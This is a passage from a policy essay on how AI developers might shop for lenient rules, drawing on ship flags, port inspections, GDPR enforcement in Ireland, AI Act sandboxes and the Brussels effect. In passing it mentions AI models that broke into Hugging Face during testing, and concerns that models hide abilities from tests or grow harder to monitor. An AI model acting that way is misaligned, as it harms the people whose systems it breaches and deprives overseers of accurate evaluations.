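Profit is unusually easy to move, though, because it has no obvious location. Larch's $400 million came from Californian research, Texan computers and French customers, and any division of it among them is partly a convention. Governments also try not to tax the same profit twice, so when Larch assigns a dollar to the island, France gives up taxing it. But France, California and New York can each apply all of their safety rules to the same model.

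The risk from a model that Larch sells also stays largely with its users and the people around them. If the island company owned the weights, a user in Lyon could still ask for help with a cyberattack, and France would have the same reason to regulate the answer. Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply to it because the relevant conduct happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs in question and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

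Some risks arise before a model has any users, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A law on testing has to apply either to whoever runs the test or to the place where the computers are. A developer could try to avoid a law that applies to whoever runs the test by having a separate company do the testing.

The top-up is also harder to copy for AI safety than it looks, because a late safety test is less useful than a late tax payment. A tax authority can collect an unpaid $35 million two years late, with interest, and be little worse off. If a haven lets Larch skip a safety test, France can require the test before the model goes on sale there, but a test two years after release cannot undo the harm the model has already done. The section on joint standards discusses whether governments could build a minimum floor for AI safety.

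## Flags of convenience and computing abroad

Shipowners can choose which country's safety law applies to their ships about as easily as Larch can set up an island subsidiary. For decades, governments have tried to limit the damage without taking that choice away. Port officials can check foreign ships, much as France can check a foreign-trained model before it goes on sale.

### Choosing a ship's law

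Every merchant ship on the high seas has to sail under a national flag. The country that registers a ship is its flag state, and normally only that country can enforce the law on board at sea. A Greek owner who registers a tanker in Liberia puts it under Liberian safety law, even if the ship never goes near Liberia.

Some countries register only ships with local owners. An open registry accepts ships from owners anywhere, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. American owners began using Panama's flag after the First World War to avoid American rules, and Liberia's became popular after the Second. The UN's law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but does not define one. In the *Saiga* case an international tribunal held that a weak link does not entitle other states to challenge a ship's registration.

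Open registries offer low fees, light regulation and ways to hide who owns a ship. The economist Guillaume Vuillemey found that a dominant motive for shipping firms to use them was to escape safety standards and possible claims for damages. The same firms often put each ship in its own company. If the ship sinks and pollutes a beach, that company may have no assets left to pay for the damage.

At the start of 2026, Liberia had 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) of shipping on its register, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. Those are about 18%, 14% and 13% of the world total. Greek owners have more tonnage than those of any other country, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

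Changing a ship's flag costs far less than moving a data centre, but the need to dock somewhere still constrains shipowners. If only the cost of switching mattered, the two-government game would predict that all owners would end up under the laxest flag.

### What port officials can do

Officials can board any ship in their country's ports, whatever flag it flies, because it is inside their territory. This is called port-state control. Most European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through an agreement called the Paris MoU, and check ships against international treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions.

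They first work out which ships are risky, using a points system described in a presentation from the UK P&I Club, a shipowners' insurer. An oil tanker gets two points for its type, one more if it is over 12 years old, and another two if its flag has one of the worst records. Five points make a ship high-risk, so an older tanker with one of those flags qualifies, but would have only three points under a good flag.

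Inspectors visit high-risk ships five to six months after the last inspection, standard ones after 10 to 12 months and low-risk ones after 24 to 36, according to Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*. Once that period ends, they must inspect the ship at its next port call (Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*). The bad flag therefore roughly doubles how often inspectors board the old tanker.

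If port authorities find serious faults on a ship, they detain it until the owner fixes the faults, and it earns nothing in the meantime. They can ban a ship they have detained repeatedly.

Each detention also counts against the flag. The agreement's members treat 7% of inspections as the tolerable share of detentions, and a flag goes on the Black List if its detentions over three years exceed

7% of inspections + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(inspections × 0.07 × 0.93).

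The last two terms make it unlikely that a flag lands on the list through bad luck. Inspectors boarded ships under Cameroon's flag 138 times between 2023 and 2025, which gives a limit of 15 detentions, and they detained 44. The White List formula subtracts the two terms instead of adding them, so Panama, with 5,731 inspections, could have up to 369 detentions, and it had 338.

Panama's rate was therefore about 5.9%, well above the average for all flags of around 4%, yet it still made the White List. Being on that list shows that a flag is comfortably inside the 7% limit, which is not a demanding standard. The ranking is more useful for identifying terrible flags. In 2019 inspectors detained 12% of the Black List ships they boarded and 2.2% of the White List ships, according to IIMS's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2019 shows port state detention rate is down*.

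The long-run record is mixed. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2000* gives 1,764 detentions for that year. In 2025 there were 688, from 16,474 inspections, along with 19 bans (Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026)). The share of inspections that ended in detention has moved like this:

| Year | Detention rate |
|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | about 5% |
| 2016 | 3.87% |
| 2018 | 3.20% |
| 2020 | 2.94% |
| 2022 | 4.27% |
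| 2023 | 3.86% |
| 2024 | 4.03% |
| 2025 | 4.18% |

(The figure for 2005–2008 comes from Offshore Energy's *2008 Annual Report on Port State Control*.)

These rates are a poor guide to the condition of the whole fleet, because officials pick the ships they suspect most. Better targeting would push the rate up even if ships were improving. Paris MoU officials looked for a particular kind of fault behind the recent rise and found none, and they worry that standards may be slipping. In the Asia-Pacific region, by contrast, the rate fell in 2025 even though inspectors made a record 35,546 visits, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

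### A race to the middle

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that open registries had started a race to the middle rather than to the bottom. Governments, international organisations and unions kept substandard ships out of some of the most profitable trade, and open registries raised their standards in response. The old maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat by opening second registries with lighter rules to keep shipowners from leaving.

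Port inspections change the payoffs in the two-government game. A lax flag is still cheaper to register under, but ships that fly it lose time in port, so a registry that undercuts the others may lose customers. DeSombre credits union campaigns and trade restrictions as well as inspections.

The three largest registries are now all on the White List. The Maritime Executive reports that Panama had dropped off the list and regained its place partly by screening new registrations more strictly and dealing with risky ships before they reached European ports. Panama lost about 5% of its tonnage over the same period. Its willingness to turn ships away suggests that it cared about more than immediate fee income.

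France or Germany could inspect Panamanian ships without Panama's agreement once the ships entered their ports, and this is the part of the history that is useful for AI.

### Tankers that stay away

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments capped the price of Russian oil and put sanctions on many of the ships that carried it outside the cap. Much of the trade moved to a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with unclear owners and doubtful insurance. In October 2026, 184 of the 285 tankers that carried Russian oil belonged to this fleet, and 93% of those 184 were more than 15 years old (KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026)). Almost 1,500 tankers were in this kind of trade at the start of the year if Iranian and Venezuelan oil is included, according to Insurance Journal's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026).

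At first many of the Russian tankers used ordinary open registries. Western governments pressed those registries to expel them, and several did. Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow tanker, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds, as CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) describes. (CREA is a research group that tracks fossil-fuel trade.)

Some owners then turned to false flags, using forged papers or registries that did not exist. In the first nine months of 2025, 113 vessels in the Russian trade sailed under a false flag at some point, carrying 11 million tonnes of oil worth €4.7 billion (CREA, *Flags of inconvenience*, 2025). A falsely flagged ship has no valid insurance. It also has no nationality, so any country's navy may board it on the high seas.

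European governments used that power, and the number of falsely flagged shadow tankers fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026. Such tankers loaded no Russian oil from July to September, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026).

The tankers kept sailing, and many now fly the Russian flag. CREA counted 107 vessels that joined Russia's register between January 2025 and June 2026. Another 86 joined between July and early October (FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026)). By October, Russian-flagged ships were making 44% of the shadow fleet's shipments. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) points out that a genuine flag, even Russia's, removes the best legal ground European states had for stopping these ships.

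Other owners keep changing flags. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Twenty of them came from the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and by October 12 those twenty had switched again, mostly to Russia's.

False flags have meanwhile spread in the wider fleet. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, counted 587 falsely flagged ships worldwide on 25 November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). On 1 December an EU naval force boarded one suspected ship, the tanker *Soufia 1*, in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless. The IMO adopted guidelines on ship registration in April, but no binding international rules cover it (Port Technology, *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations*).

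Port inspections do little about any of this. Paris MoU officials acknowledge that substandard ships can pass along their coasts without calling at a port, which puts them outside the normal system. The flag rankings miss these ships as well. In 2025 inspectors boarded four Russian-flagged ships and detained none, and Russia sits on the Grey List, above Belize and Vanuatu. (The EU has barred most Russian-flagged ships from its ports since 2022.)

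Coastal countries still bear the risk. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board, then drifted for more than a month. Russia sent no salvage team, so Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the ship.

Shadow fleet owners can avoid European ports because they have customers elsewhere. In October, China took 30% of the Russian oil the fleet carried and India took 15%, while the destination of nearly half was unknown. Most shipowners don't have that option. Even a shadow fleet of 1,500 tankers is only about 2% of the world's larger merchant ships, so port inspections still affect most of the industry.

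### What computing abroad gets a developer

Larch could use a foreign data centre rather as a shipowner uses a foreign flag. If Texas regulated training, Larch could train in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia and sell the finished model to the same customers. (It would first need American permission to send its chips or weights there.)

Larch would escape only rules tied to the training site, but it would also be harder to inspect. A French official can demand documents from Larch but can't enter a building in Abu Dhabi without local consent.

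In the Gulf, announced computing capacity is much larger than what companies have installed. The campus that American and Emirati leaders unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 is planned for 5 gigawatts, but its first stage is only 200 megawatts. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the United Arab Emirates. Training one model on all of that capacity, at 40% of the chips' top speed, would reach the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take 14 months, which is too slow for a frontier developer.

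Microsoft also had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more chips, which would cut the 14 months to under four if they were running too. But Microsoft said it used its Emirati chips to run models for customers, so they are evidence of hosting abroad, not of anyone escaping a rule on training.

Southeast Asia has clearer cases of developers going abroad to get around a rule, though the rule is about chips. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. A Malaysian company could lawfully buy them and rent them to a Chinese developer without the chips ever entering China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data for a model their employer planned to build on about 300 rented servers.

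Without a law on remote access, the Commerce Department can control where a chip goes much more easily than who uses it. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to address this gap. A developer could also rent computers abroad to avoid a safety rule on training sites.

Smuggling chips is closer to flying a false flag, because it depends on shell companies and false paperwork. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for smuggled chips, which makes them less attractive, just as a falsely flagged tanker is less attractive because it lacks valid insurance.

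### Data centres under another country's law

A tanker flying the Liberian flag is subject to Liberian law even in the middle of the Atlantic. A data embassy is a similar arrangement for computers housed abroad. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre there, on premises with protections like those of an embassy.

Saudi Arabia has proposed to go much further. In April 2025 its technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow three kinds of site. The first would be for a foreign government's own use, as in Luxembourg. In the second, a company would run the data centre under a foreign country's law, by agreement with that country. In the third, an ordinary Saudi provider could host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

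The third kind looks most like an open registry, since customers could choose among legal systems without moving any computers. But Saudi Arabia would decide which foreign laws were available, and it would still control the electricity and the land. A shipowner in a dispute with Panama can change flags while the ship is at sea, but Larch could not move its data centre out of Riyadh.

The draft could also spread strict rules. If France made an agreement with Saudi Arabia that covered AI safety, French law might apply to training in Riyadh that would otherwise face no safety law. But the draft was mainly about data and who may demand access to it, so a safety agreement would need its own terms. For now, Estonia's data copies in Luxembourg are a better guide to what data embassies do, and nobody trains frontier models there.

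### Training spread over many sites

A developer might also avoid a rule on training sites by spreading training across several sites, with no main one. The chips training a model usually exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections and sit in one place. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then pool their changes, update a shared model and start again from it.

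Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model called INTELLECT-1 on computers on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so this model took about 6 × 10²² operations. That is below the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ and less than a thousandth of California's threshold.

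Frontier developers also spread their training over a few very large sites. In 2023, Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several of its own data centres.

Splitting the work doesn't get Larch under a threshold that counts all the computing used for a model. It could defeat a rule that counted each data centre separately, and it would make inspection harder, because the owner of each site would see only part of the job. If the sites were in four countries, no single government could inspect them all. But a frontier model would still need tens of thousands of chips, and each site would use enough electricity that somebody could notice.

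### Who could act as the port

Port inspections work because a ship has to unload its cargo somewhere. A model can reach customers over the internet, so the nearest equivalents to ports are companies that a developer can't easily do without.

Cloud providers are in the best position to notice a large training run because they know who is paying, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. Training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, which no provider could mistake for an ordinary order. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. A government could also forbid providers to rent out computing for such runs until the customer showed a safety plan.

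But a provider usually can't tell from the outside whether the model is dangerous, and its customers expect their data to stay private. Larch could also split its order among three providers so that none of them saw the whole job. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, so it would be policing itself. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested heavily in developers that rent their computers.

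Apple and Google already review the apps in their stores, though only as finished products, and can remove an app in a single country. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as unlawful, hoping they would block it in Germany. Apple and Google could in principle ask for proof of safety testing before listing a chatbot. But removing an app is a weak penalty for a developer, because people can open the same chatbot in a web browser, and businesses that build on a model don't get it from an app store.

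Large customers could ask for more. Before signing a big contract, a bank or health service can insist on seeing test results, an outside audit and a record of past incidents, and can go to another developer if the answers are poor. But it will mostly ask about risks to itself. A bank has good reason to check whether a model leaks account details, and much less reason to check whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. Governments are also large customers, and they could include requirements on these wider risks in their contracts.

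Any of these inspectors would need to know what to look for. Port officials work from detailed treaties, and much of what they check is simple. Faulty fire doors and similar openings made up 3.1% of the faults they found in 2025. An AI inspector could check equally simple things, such as whether outsiders had tested the model, whether the weights were secure and whether the developer had reported past incidents. Finding out whether a model was hiding an ability during tests would be much harder.

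The port system's use of delay might also work well for AI. Developers with good records could get quick checks, while those that trained under a lax regime would wait for a full examination before each release. Baidu's six-month wait suggests how harmful that could be to a developer. Developers might then prefer a stricter home regime, as shipowners have reason to prefer a flag on the White List.

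This would do little about a developer with its own route to market. A Chinese company that trains on Chinese clouds and sells to Chinese customers could ignore Western inspectors, just as the shadow fleet sells its oil without entering European ports. Inspecting 98% of the industry would also be less reassuring for AI than it is for shipping, because a few such tankers threaten particular coasts, while a model able to help start a pandemic could do harm everywhere.

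App stores and customers also could not check models that are still in testing, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Inspectors would have to go to the developer or the data centre where the tests run.

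## Choosing a lenient regulator inside a shared market

A shipowner who changes flags comes under a different country's safety law. A company that moves its European head office from Paris to Dublin stays under the same EU law, but a different national authority may enforce it. If officials in Dublin enforce it more slowly or leniently, the company gets lighter regulation and keeps all its European customers.

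### One authority in charge

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in every member state since May 2018. Its rules are the same everywhere, but national authorities enforce them. Under the one-stop shop arrangement, a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with one lead authority. Legal 500's *The EDPB Flexes Its Muscles* explains that this is the authority in the country of the company's main establishment, usually its European head office. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have their main establishments in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads on complaints about them from anywhere in the EU.

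Ireland's data protection authority became OpenAI's lead regulator in the EU in February 2024, when OpenAI's Dublin company took over the European service. Before that, OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU, so any national data protection authority there could investigate ChatGPT, as Italy's did in 2023.

To choose its data regulator, a company has to move some real decision-making power to that regulator's country, which is more than a shipowner has to do to choose a flag. In January 2019 France fined Google €50 million without waiting for Ireland, because Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to decide how the company used the data in question.

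Most of the American companies came to Ireland for low taxes and English-speaking staff. Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, long before the one-stop shop existed, so we can't conclude that they came for a lenient data regulator. But their presence gave Ireland a reason to be lenient, because Ireland gets the jobs and tax revenue while about 99% of the EU residents its regulator is supposed to protect live in other countries.

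### Ten years from complaint to fine

In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The regulator declined to investigate. Schrems went to court, and the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that allowed such transfers in 2015, then its replacement in July 2020.

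The next month Ireland opened an inquiry into the transfers by Facebook's parent company, now called Meta. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) describes the inquiry as one the regulator began on its own initiative, so the eventual fine did not formally result from Schrems's complaint.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Court proceedings halt the inquiry | August 2020 – May 2021 | 9 |
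| Ireland investigates and writes a draft decision | May 2021 – July 2022 | 14 |
| Other authorities object and the dispute is settled | July 2022 – April 2023 | 9 |
| Ireland issues the final decision | April – May 2023 | 1 |

Ireland's draft decision would have made Meta suspend the data transfers but would not have fined it, because Ireland thought adding a fine would be disproportionate. A lead authority has to show its draft to the other authorities concerned, and four of the 47 objected that Meta should pay a fine, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Meta Fined a Record $1.3 Billion for EU Data Protection Violations*.

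When a lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit. The board can overrule the lead authority by a two-thirds vote, or by a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds in time. On 13 April 2023 it told Ireland to fine Meta. Ireland's decision of 12 May set the fine at €1.2 billion and gave Meta five months to suspend future transfers (PogoWasRight, *Meta fined record $1.3 billion for violating EU privacy rules*).

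This was the largest GDPR fine ever, though it came to about 1% of Meta's 2022 revenue. The suspension never took effect, because the EU approved a new data agreement with the United States that July. Meta appealed the fine.

The case shows that a few determined authorities can overturn a lenient decision, but only once there is a decision to object to. The largest part of the delay came between 2013 and 2020, when the board had no draft to overrule. Other authorities can take urgent measures on their own territory, as Norway did against Meta's targeted advertising in 2023, but these normally last no more than three months.

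### How lenient was Ireland?

Schrems later founded noyb, a privacy group that became one of the Irish regulator's fiercest critics. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb complained that Facebook was forcing users to accept personalised advertising. The regulator issued its final decision four years and seven months later. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, another critic, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

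Delay can have innocent causes, so the fines that Ireland proposed before other authorities objected are better evidence.

| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, 2022 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta transfers, 2023 | none | €1.2 billion |

The board settled nine disputes of this kind between 2020 and 2023. Ireland was the lead authority in eight of them, and each time the board made it toughen its decision. In the advertising case, the board also told Ireland to open a new investigation. Ireland sued, arguing that the board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025.

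Ireland is the lead regulator for so many of the largest companies that it would probably have had the most disputes even if it were no more lenient than other countries. The ninth dispute was about a French decision, and the board made the French regulator raise its fine too.

The Irish regulator says it has to follow fair procedures carefully or lose in court, because the companies it faces can afford to challenge every step. The nine-month halt in the Meta inquiry supports this. The regulator can also point to more than €4 billion in fines by the end of 2025, over half the total for the whole EU. That figure overstates its record, because well over half of the money came from cases in which the board had overruled it, and companies have tied up much of the money in appeals. But four fines in 2024 and 2025, on Meta, LinkedIn and TikTok, came to nearly €1.2 billion and drew no objections.

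The draft fines suggest that Ireland's regulator was too lenient in the early years, and its later record suggests that pressure from other authorities helped to change that. Neither shows why it was lenient. A regulator might propose a small fine because it wants to please an important employer or because it expects to have to defend the decision before a sceptical judge.

A newer law is meant to reduce the delay by making national procedures more uniform. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes much of the delay to differences between those procedures. The law came into force in January 2026 but covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*.

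According to Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR enforcement*, negotiators agreed in June 2025 to limit simple cases to 12 months and complex cases to 15 months, which can be extended once by up to 12 more. The Meta inquiry would have met the extended limit, not counting the court's halt, but the noyb complaint would have exceeded it by more than a year.

The lead authority must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so they can raise concerns before it has spent a year on a draft. Companies will still be able to go to court, and the deadlines can do little to prevent that.

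### What the AI Act did differently

The EU did not give frontier developers a lead authority of this kind. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. If Larch moved its European head office from Paris to Dublin, the same officials in Brussels would still supervise its models.

The 2026 amendments to the act also gave the AI Office exclusive charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider makes both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Larch's own chatbot therefore falls under the AI Office, along with the model behind it. But if a French bank builds a lending system on Larch's model, national authorities generally supervise that system.

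Even there, the act avoids the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which one slow authority can hold up all the others. It follows product-safety law instead, so each country's market surveillance authority checks what is on sale there. France could act against a dangerous hiring system from an Irish company without waiting for Ireland. If neither the Commission nor another member state objected within three months, the other countries would have to restrict the system too.

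Some providers can still choose who assesses them. A few high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, may need an assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. The act lets the provider choose any notified body, so a provider could look for the most lenient one. Most other providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance and have no outside assessor to choose.

Putting one office in charge of frontier models stops developers from choosing among regulators, but it lets them concentrate their lobbying on that office and removes a check on lenient enforcement. Four data-protection authorities could force Ireland to fine Meta, but no national authority can force the AI Office to fine Larch. If the Commission goes easy on developers because it fears a trade dispute with Washington or wants to attract investment, enforcement will be lenient across the whole EU.

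### A small office in Brussels

The AI Office had few staff when its enforcement powers began in August. The unit that evaluates models had 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In September, the *New York Times* counted about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The Irish data regulator, which critics have long called understaffed, has more than 200. Eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the AI enforcement team to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). AI Founders expects the present team to act mostly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

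The office has started quickly for its size. It sent formal questions to developers within three weeks, and extra ones to those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler notes that it also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

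So far these are only questions. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers and campaigners urged EU leaders to make sure the questions are followed by evaluations and, if necessary, by fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for staff who could verify those claims.

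Even with more staff, it is unclear how far the AI Office could have punished the break-in, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models and the act generally exempts testing before release.

National authorities are further behind. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact for the act, but only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list by March 2026. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes officials struggling with limited capacity and national systems that do not fit together. Ireland, for example, is setting up a new AI office to work alongside its existing industry regulators, according to BDO's *EU AI Act*.

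The delay to the high-risk rules gives these authorities until December 2027 to prepare for many systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. If some countries still have no working authority by those dates, a company could sell a doubtful system there first and hope that nobody elsewhere noticed. This would work only if the company stayed out of the stricter countries.

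### Shopping for a sandbox

The act does let countries compete over regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new AI system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. Every member state must have at least one. The amendments moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). National sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems, and small companies get priority, so they matter more to a start-up than to Larch.

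Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies apply to whichever country seems least demanding. For example, a start-up in Lyon that has built software to rank job applicants could look for a sandbox whose staff interpret the rules on bias leniently. As long as it follows the agreed plan in good faith, it can't be fined under the act for breaches during the tests. It then receives a report on what it did, which inspectors and notified bodies must "take positively into account" when they assess the software.

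If authorities across the EU give sandbox reports equal weight, a report from the most lenient sandbox becomes as useful as one from the strictest. The Commission can issue guidelines that would give sandbox participation the same legal effect everywhere in the EU. Without a common standard for the tests, such guidelines would make lenient sandboxes more attractive.

For now, companies gain only a modest benefit from choosing a lenient sandbox. A sandbox can't certify that a system complies with the act or suspend other laws, and the company remains liable if its tests harm someone. The company also has to show its trade secrets to officials who may be dealing with its competitors. A company with good lawyers may prefer to skip the sandbox. Ahern's warning was also a prediction, because in June 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running and 16 countries had published no detailed plans.

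Ahern also sees a case for competition. Sandboxes that give clear answers quickly should attract more applicants, which puts pressure on other sandboxes to improve. A country that offers companies a single contact might do better than one that sends them to a dozen regulators. Spain received 44 applications for its first round and accepted 12, including tools for credit scoring and facial recognition. It plans to publish technical guides from the tests and a report on best practice, so other countries could learn from its work without first losing companies to it.

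Financial regulators went through something similar after Britain opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. By 2024, about 70% of EU countries had one. This shows that governments copy each other's schemes, but it doesn't show whether they pick the best ones to copy. Studies have linked sandboxes to more investment in start-ups, but policymakers reported mixed results on whether they increased competition. Ahern notes that there is little research on whether sandboxes work.

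Investment is also a measure of what sandboxes do for companies. The job applicants whom the Lyon software ranks don't choose where it is tested, and they may live in any EU country. A sandbox could become popular because its staff are expert or because they are easily satisfied, and countries couldn't tell which from the number of applications. They could find out by publishing the exit reports and tracking complaints about each system after it goes on sale. Member states compared their experience of sandboxes at a November 2026 meeting of the European AI Board, where they coordinate how they apply the act.

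## Complying everywhere, adapting locally or withdrawing

A frontier developer can choose how to respond to a sales-based rule, even though it can't choose its AI Act regulator or escape the act by moving. Larch could change its product for customers everywhere, change it only for those in the regulated market, or stop selling there.

American manufacturers faced this choice after Californian voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. The law requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Josephson explains in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* that many companies put the warning on everything they sold, even in other states, because adding one labelling machine to the production line cost less than running a second line or guessing which boxes would end up in California.

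### The cost of a second version

Suppose Larch earns $900 million a year in Europe, and the EU starts requiring a safer model, which costs Larch $200 million a year to provide. If Larch sells the safer model everywhere, it also loses $150 million a year in other countries, where some customers prefer a rival's less cautious model. Selling it only in Europe avoids that loss, but Larch then has to pay for a second version.

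| Response | Yearly cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 200 + 150 = 350 |
| Adapt locally, if a second version costs 20 | 220 |
| Adapt locally, if a second version costs 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Withdraw from Europe | 900 |

Larch adapts locally if the second version is cheap and complies everywhere if it is expensive. The switch comes at $150 million, the amount Larch would lose elsewhere by selling only the safer model. In a country where it earned just $100 million, it would withdraw, because even the cheapest way of complying costs more than that. (These figures are invented.)

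Withdrawal can also be temporary. Larch could launch in the United States first and in Europe six months later, after its lawyers and engineers have finished the work needed to comply with European rules.

### When one market's rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). In 1970 Congress allowed California to set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country. Congress raised the national standard to California's level in 1990, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer limits. Scholars call this a *de jure* effect because governments copied the rule. California's Proposition 65 had a *de facto* effect because companies followed it in states that had not adopted it.

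In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford set out five conditions under which companies apply one market's strict rules worldwide. The market has to be large compared with the company's alternatives, so that leaving would hurt the company. The government has to want strict rules and have the staff and expertise to catch and punish violations. The thing it regulates must be inelastic, meaning that a company can't escape the rules by moving it. Hazardous waste fails this condition because producers can ship it to a country with weaker enforcement.

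Finally, the product must be hard to divide into one version for the strict market and another for everyone else. Mergers are an extreme case. Two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so a European veto stops the merger everywhere.

Bradford gives a data protection example: Google changed its practices worldwide because it couldn't reliably tell which users were European. Facebook found it easier to separate them. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one. Facebook promised everyone the same privacy controls, but the users it moved could no longer invoke European law if it broke the promise.

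### A training rule, a testing rule and a label

Applying the five conditions gives different results for different AI rules. Suppose the EU considers three rules for models sold in Europe: developers must remove dangerous biology from the training data, outsiders must test each model before release, and AI-made images must carry a visible label.

| Condition | Training data | Testing before release | Image labels |
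|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Must justify a costly change to the model | Must justify some delay | Almost any market is big enough |
| Regulatory capacity | Weak: inspectors would have to search trillions of words | Moderate: inspectors can read test reports but need experts to judge them | Strong: anyone can make an image and look |
| Wish for strict rules | Weak: the AI Act has no such rule | Mixed: the act requires testing, but not always by outsiders | Strong: the act already has rules on marking AI-made content |
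| Inelastic target | Yes, wherever training happens | Yes, wherever testing happens | Yes, wherever the image generator runs |
| Hard to divide | Usually | The results are, but the delay isn't | No |

The training rule has the best chance of changing models worldwide, if the EU could enforce it. Josephson cites research by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung on how early a developer has to "fork" its product, or split it into two versions. An early fork is expensive because the developer has to repeat every later step. To offer Americans a model that had learned the biology, Larch might have to pay for a second training run. It could instead try to fork later by training one model without the biology and adding it afterwards for customers outside Europe.

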